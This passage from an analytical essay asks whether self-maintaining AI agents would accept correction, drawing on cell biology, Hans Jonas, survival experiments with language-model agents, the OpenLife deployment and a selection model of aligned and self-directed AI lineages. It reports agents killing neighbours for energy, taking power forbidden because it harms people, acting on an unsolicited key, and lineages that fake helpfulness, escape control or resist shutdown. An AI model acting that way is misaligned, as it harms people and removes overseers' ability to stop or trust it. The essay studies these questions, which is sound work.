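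When an amoeba responds to the first signal, it is as autonomous as *E. coli*. A defender of the argument could say that the amoeba stops being autonomous once it joins the slug. But if we define autonomy so that a system loses it whenever it accepts a harmful correction, "autonomous systems resist correction" is true by definition, and we can't use it to predict what a self-maintaining system will do.

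### Why cells comply

The amoebae in a slug are often close relatives, and nearly all the cells in an animal's body descend from one fertilised egg. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 why this matters. An inherited tendency to make sacrifices can spread if

rb > c

where c is what the individual loses in reproduction, b is what the recipient gains, and r measures how closely they are related. For the cells of one body, r is close to 1, so natural selection favours a cell's death whenever the rest of the body gains more than the cell loses. A liver cell loses very little, because it has no descendants in the next generation except through the animal's eggs or sperm.

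Honeybees have a lower r. If a queen mates with twelve males, her workers are related to each other by about 0.29 on average. Each worker is related to the queen's sons by 0.25 but to other workers' sons by only about 0.15, which helps explain why workers eat one another's eggs.

Rare cancers show what can happen when a cell's interests differ from the body's. Tasmanian devils spread a facial cancer by biting one another, so its cells can outlive the animal they arose in. *Multicellularity in animals* discusses conflict within animals' bodies more broadly and describes many species that don't meet the conditions biologists expect multicellular life to need.

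A self-maintaining machine would not share genes with its operators, nor would hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped it to respond to them. The compliance of cells shows that a self-maintaining system can accept correction, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to do so unless people design, train or select it to.

Cells also fall short of full corrigibility because they can't check whether the source of a signal is entitled to correct them. A purified death signal added in a laboratory can kill a cell just as one from a neighbouring cell can.

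The body as a whole accepts correction from outside far less readily. After a kidney transplant, for example, the patient's immune system will usually attack the new organ unless doctors suppress the immune response. The killer lymphocytes that remove cancer cells take part in the attack, even though the patient may need the kidney to live.

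## What happens when self-maintaining agents depend on people

A liver cell stays alive only while other cells keep signalling to it, so those cells can kill it by stopping their signals. An artificial agent that needed people for electricity, money or repairs might be correctable for much the same reason. It could have survival as a goal and still accept correction, because it couldn't survive without the people correcting it. The second step of the argument, which infers resistance to correction from a goal of survival, would then fail for as long as the agent depended on those people.

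An agent's dependence on people might make it useful to them, give them the power to stop it, or make it willing to be stopped. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a prisoner relies on the guards for every meal, which gives the guards a great deal of power, but the prisoner may do nothing useful for them and may be planning to escape.

### Needful freedom

Needing people may not prevent an agent from being autonomous. Jonas thought that every living thing combines independence with need, and called the combination "needful freedom". A bacterium's form has some independence, because it outlasts the molecules that make it up. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020), in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life’s Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas’ Philosophical Biology*, quote Jonas as calling the exercise of this freedom "a stern necessity". The bacterium must constantly renew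 itself, so it needs new matter and a world to get it from.

On this account, no autonomous system is self-sufficient. A robot that repaired itself with materials from a human supplier could be as autonomous as a bacterium living on broth supplied by a laboratory. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux stress that for Jonas, self-preservation does not mean staying unchanged, so a self-maintaining machine wouldn't have to treat every change as a threat.

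An organism can depend completely on something and still harm it, as a tapeworm harms its host. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, Jonas wrote that the outside world matters to an organism only through the organism's interest in its own life-process, an interest he called "by constitution egoistic".

In *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, Marcos (2023) outlines two criticisms of Jonas. The first is that he applies the word "freedom" to organisms, and the second is that he leaves out reproduction. The first is largely about wording, since the point about dependence holds without the word. The second matters more for machines, because the kinds of dependent agent that get copied will be the ones that become common.

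### Language-model agents short of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. It was modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for sugar. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 by reaching a square with food, and died when its energy ran out. It could also give energy to a neighbour, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

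In the scarcity test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In a separate test, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was safe on one map but led through poison on the other, and the prompt warned that any agent stepping on the poison would die soon.

| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
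|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, which they attribute to the reasoning about survival found throughout human writing. One agent apologised to its neighbour before attacking, explaining that it needed the energy to survive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, gave energy away in 83% of the scarcity trials.

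The results are weaker evidence for a general survival drive than they first appear. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into the poison every time. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six when the prompt called it a player in a simulation game. If the wording had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop, if real, would show instinct, because the model attacked less once it thought it was playing. But a model that wrote whatever suited the scene might also attack less when told it was in a game.

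The treasure test comes closer to the second step of the argument because obeying an instruction conflicted with staying alive, although nobody tried to switch the agents off. Four models obeyed in only a third of the poisoned trials. However, even the models that always obeyed advanced just 6.7 squares on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe map, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that foresaw this could not complete the task and lost nothing by turning back. Its refusal would be consistent with valuing survival either as a means or as an end.

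Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, ran a similar test in which the agents could harm people to stay alive. Four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a power grid that also supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt told them that using the grid was forbidden because it harmed people.

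In the scarcest setting, all four copies could have survived if each had taken 2.5 units from the battery. Some of the 11 models almost never used the grid, while others used it up to 36 times in one run, even when power was plentiful. Scarcity substantially increased grid use in nearly half the models. The agents and the people competed for the same supply, and depending on something that people also need gives an agent no particular reason to benefit them.

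### Six agents on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) describe a longer experiment, in which they ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had long-term memories and access to websites, messaging and payments. Two used Claude, two used Gemini, one used GPT, and one used Gemma, a smaller model, on a local computer. None had an assigned task. Each call to a language model drew money from a budget, and the researchers counted running out of money as death.

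At first the software woke the agents every five minutes, so they spent most of their daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. One agent, which named itself sami, rewrote the file describing it to begin with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose standard prompt describes the agent as a personal assistant. The prompt includes the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this instruction and a rule that kept idle agents quiet. They also told each agent that it was artificial life, and changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" in the agents' records to "Self" and "Other".

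To measure the effect, they sorted about 10,500 messages from the agents' chat channels. They counted a message as a reaction if anyone else had written in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. The agents had mostly reacted to others before the changes, and their spontaneous activity rose steeply afterwards.

Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the rise came from any one change. An agent told that it is artificial life may behave as it thinks artificial life would. The agents could also read about the project, and they sometimes discussed it. The researchers kept adding new software throughout, often at the agents' request. The agents also wrote less in the later weeks, which makes the measure less reliable. When there are fewer messages, each is less likely to follow another within 15 minutes, so more will count as spontaneous even if the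 agents have no more initiative than before.

The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going, even with more activity. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays, equal to eight hours of the allowance.

Part of the difficulty was external, because websites often ask for a phone number or a test that only people are meant to pass. Masumori and colleagues also observed that a language model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. The agents did take some steps to sustain themselves, including making a joint plan for surviving the loss of the computer that hosted one of them.

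The experiment is weak evidence about the argument's first step, from biological autonomy to a goal of survival. Masumori and colleagues don't claim self-production or closure for their agents. The agents rewrote the files that shaped their later behaviour, but they didn't make the chips or the language models they ran on. The budget resembles hunger only loosely, because people decided what a zero balance meant and when to add money. An agent with no money still has its files, so it is precarious only in the extrinsic sense.

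### Alignment as compatible persistence

Masumori and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion for AI safety, suggesting that we can understand alignment as "compatibility among persistence conditions" instead of obedience. On this view, an agent is aligned if what it needs to continue fits with what people need. Their agents rely on budgets, online platforms, human oversight and recognition from other agents. If an agent would lose that support by behaving badly, looking after itself includes behaving well. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) likewise calls obedience "an insufficient normative target".

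The researchers report that so far they have not seen the agents escalate in harmful ways, seize resources or try to escape containment. People controlled the agents' money, watched what they did and could halt any of them, so the researchers don't offer this as a guarantee of safety. They report no test of whether an agent would resist being halted.

Dependence may not explain the good conduct. Developers had already trained the underlying models to avoid many kinds of harm. After the first weeks, the allowance also removed much of the pressure to earn a living, and an agent with so little money had few chances to do anything drastic.

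Compatible persistence could also work against correction. Suppose a writing agent's readers paid all its bills. The agent would benefit them, and its survival would fit what they wanted. But if its developer found a fault and tried to switch it off, the readers might object along with the agent.

Shkolnikov recommends relying less on incentives. If an agent adapts over a long period, its hard constraints and the limits of its authority would be kept outside the part that adapts. The agent could learn to spend its money more carefully, but its learning could not change the rule about who may halt it. This would protect people's power to stop the agent even if it gained nothing by cooperating.

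### When helping people pays

Compatible persistence can keep agents helpful only if the helpful ones do at least as well as the rest. Dependence on people doesn't ensure this. Drug companies grow *E. coli* to make insulin, and every cell in the tank lives on the company's sugar. But making insulin takes energy and material, so a cell that loses the insulin gene tends to grow faster, and its descendants can take over. One remedy is to put the insulin gene on the same small loop of DNA as a gene for antibiotic resistance, then add the antibiotic. Only cells that keep the loop then survive, although the cells are no more dependent on the company than before.

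Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a similar problem for AI. They consider lineages, or groups of copies that share the same weights and policy. In each generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment, a copy can take the "aligned" action, which devotes a fraction c of its resources to a service to people, or the "self-directed" action, which devotes all of them to making more copies. "Aligned" here describes what a copy does, whatever its motives.

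In each generation there is a probability p of a shock that stops every copy in a lineage at once. It could be a flaw in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. People then restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. Restoration by people produces h_H copies for each copy they choose to restore. The lineage may also have some ability to restore itself, which adds h_A copies for every copy it had. If people give no rewards in normal times, the average number of copies that each copy leaves is:

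| Action | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A | m |

Here m is the number of copies that a self-directed copy leaves in a normal generation.

Suppose the chance of a shock in each generation is 2% and helping people uses 10% of a copy's resources. After a shock, people restore every copy that helped them and no others, and the lineage can't restore itself. Over fifty generations with one shock, a lineage that never helps people dies out. A lineage that always helps survives but gives up a tenth of its growth in each of the other 49 generations. A lineage whose copies help 20% of the time gives up only 2% in each of those generations, and people restore a fifth of its copies after the shock. It ends up about 13 times as large as the lineage that always helps. Helping people works like insurance, and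 a lineage does best when it helps a moderate amount.

Lo and Zhao prove that, in the long run, natural selection favours lineages that take the aligned action with probability

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where r = 2s − 1, provided that people target their help better than chance. If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, f is 0 or 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for help that goes to self-directed copies by mistake, and the third subtracts for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

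Selection favours some alignment only if s is above

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

or, for a given s, only if h_A/h_H is below

h_max = rp / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, (1 − p)c is 0.098. If the lineage can't restore itself, s_min is (0.098 + 0.02)/(0.098 + 0.04), or about 0.855. People would therefore have to restore more than 85.5% of the aligned copies and fewer than 14.5% of the others. If people make no mistakes, h_max is 0.02/0.098, or about 0.204. The lineage would stop helping people once it could restore about a fifth as many copies as they could.

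These are the shares of aligned action that selection favours in this case:

| Accuracy of targeting, s | h_A/h_H = 0 | h_A/h_H = 0.1 | h_A/h_H = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result depends on copies acting independently, so that some help people while others don't. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage whose copies all do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping. With the same costs and perfect targeting, it favours always helping only if h_A/h_H is below about 0.006.

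### How autonomy replaces service

A lineage might improve its own recovery by spending part of its normal output on backups, and Lo and Zhao compare the return on this with the return on helping people. A unit of resources spent on service yields r·h_H/c copies after a shock, which is 10 copies with perfect targeting (r = 1), h_H = 1 and c = 0.10. In the example above, the lineage helps people 20% of the time and uses 10% of its resources when it does, so it spends 2% of its resources on service overall. Once a unit spent on backups yields more than 10 copies, backups are the more efficient insurance, and selection abruptly switches to favouring spending the whole 2% on them.

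Alignment can also disappear without any new technology. If the number of copies doubles while people's total capacity to restore them stays the same, each copy would get half as much help on average. A lineage's h_A/h_H would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, and its share of aligned action would fall from 10.2% to 0.4%. Lo and Zhao show that this loss becomes permanent if lineages can keep growing without people.

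People may also stop checking which copies deserve their help. Checking takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit of better-behaved AI. In the model, people who check become rarer unless they keep enough of the benefit for themselves. This result is less convincing because Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait, whereas a government could pay inspectors out of taxes. Their dilution and backup results don't rely on that assumption.

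Selection may favour some aligned activity but not enough to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of input values from illustrative ranges, assuming that lineages could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough aligned activity to sustain the population as AI became very abundant in only 2.4% of the combinations. The figure rose to 36.4% when, in normal times, people also rewarded the copies they favoured with a fifth of a copy's usual output. Lo and Zhao warn against reading these figures as probabilities, since nobody has good estimates of the inputs.

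In the model, complete dependence protects people even when selection favours too little service. If lineages can't restore themselves, and people lose the ability to restore them as the human population shrinks, AI can't drive that population to zero, because fewer people restore fewer copies and the harm falls. This protection comes from the AI's own collapse, so it doesn't require any willingness to be stopped, but it comes only after people have suffered considerable losses.

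### Penalties and apparent compliance

People can influence which systems spread without waiting for a shock, by refusing to deploy a system or withholding computing power from it. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty π that removes a fraction of a copy's descendants if an evaluation classes the copy as self-directed. A lineage can respond by helping people, by only looking helpful to the evaluators, or by copying itself through channels that people don't control.

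In their example, real help reduces a lineage's growth by 10%, looking helpful reduces it by 15% and escaping reduces it by 20%. The evaluation gets one case in ten wrong, so some helpful copies are penalised and some self-directed ones are missed. The table gives each lineage's growth as a fraction of what it would be without the penalty or any of these reductions.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Really helpful | Looks helpful | Escapes |
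|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Lineages that really help do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-directed lineages do better if the penalty is weaker. If it is more severe, the evaluators' mistakes harm helpful lineages so much that faking helpfulness becomes the better strategy.

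Better evaluation would do more good here than harsher punishment. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5%, real help would grow faster than both alternatives, even at a penalty of 100%. This assumes that looking helpful would take the same effort as before, although fooling a more accurate evaluation would probably take more. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which strong pressure against misbehaviour visible in models' reasoning led the models to hide it.

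Alignment produced by penalties may not last after the penalties end. If serving people reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per AI generation, and people restore copies regardless of how they behave, a fully aligned lineage shrinks relative to a self-directed one. With fifty AI generations in a human generation, its relative size falls to about 8% of what it was in one human generation.

### Power to stop an agent

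An agent's dependence on people in general gives little power to the particular people who are entitled to correct it. A corner shop depends on its customers, but no single customer can close it by leaving, because the others keep it going. The OpenLife researchers could stop an agent easily because they paid the agents' allowance and ran the system. If sami had been earning $15 a day from strangers, it would have depended on people just as much, but withholding the allowance would no longer have stopped it. To stop it, the researchers would have needed control of its computers or accounts.

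Strangers also gain influence over an agent that depends on them. Another OpenLife agent, liv, accepted a digital access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the key. An agent that has to please anyone who might pay or help it may change what it does for people who have no right to direct it, which makes it easier to influence without making it corrigible.

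Cutting off supplies is a limited form of correction because it can stop an agent but can't give it a better goal or repair a faulty part. An agent with savings or a charged battery can also carry on for a while, perhaps long enough to find another supplier.

People may become less able to use their power over an agent if they also depend on it. Lo and Zhao apply their insurance argument to people who can either rely on AI or keep the ability to manage without it. If keeping that ability reduces reproductive success by 30% and AI systems fail in 3% of human generations, selection favours keeping it only 10% of the time. Lo and Zhao assume that people can impose penalties only in proportion to their independence, so the strongest penalty available would also fall to 10% of its maximum. As in the rest of their model of human behaviour, this change happens through natural selection, although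 laws and budgets could bring it about much faster. But the basic difficulty is familiar, since a hospital that can't run without its software will hesitate to switch it off.

### Willingness to be stopped

An agent that depends on people can have a reason to let them stop it. The robot whose owner opened doors for it kept more of its options by leaving her switch alone than by disabling it and losing her help. An agent has a similar reason to comply with a pause if it expects people to restart it afterward and to withdraw their support if it resists.

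Dependence on people gives an agent less reason to accept a permanent shutdown than to accept other corrections. An agent that won't run again has nothing to gain from people's goodwill, unless it cares about something that will outlast it. It might even have a reason to build up savings or backups before the shutdown, while it still seems cooperative.

Lo and Zhao's model can't show whether an agent would comply with a coordinated shutdown, because its copies have no way to accept or refuse one. Selection in the model favours lineages that come back afterwards, and people bring back the lineages that help them. A lineage could therefore do well by being very useful to people and very hard to keep switched off.

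The shutdown tests on language models measured whether a model complied, but not how compliance changes with dependence. Researchers could test this with agents like those in OpenLife. They could tell some agents that they will be halted for a day and others that they will be permanently deleted, and give half of each group enough money of their own to keep running. If dependence makes agents willing to be stopped, those with their own money should resist more. If agents are willing only to be paused, those facing deletion should resist even when the allowance is their only money. The researchers would need to repeat the test with the instruction against self-preservation in place, since an agent could stop because of that instruction rather than because it depends on anyone.
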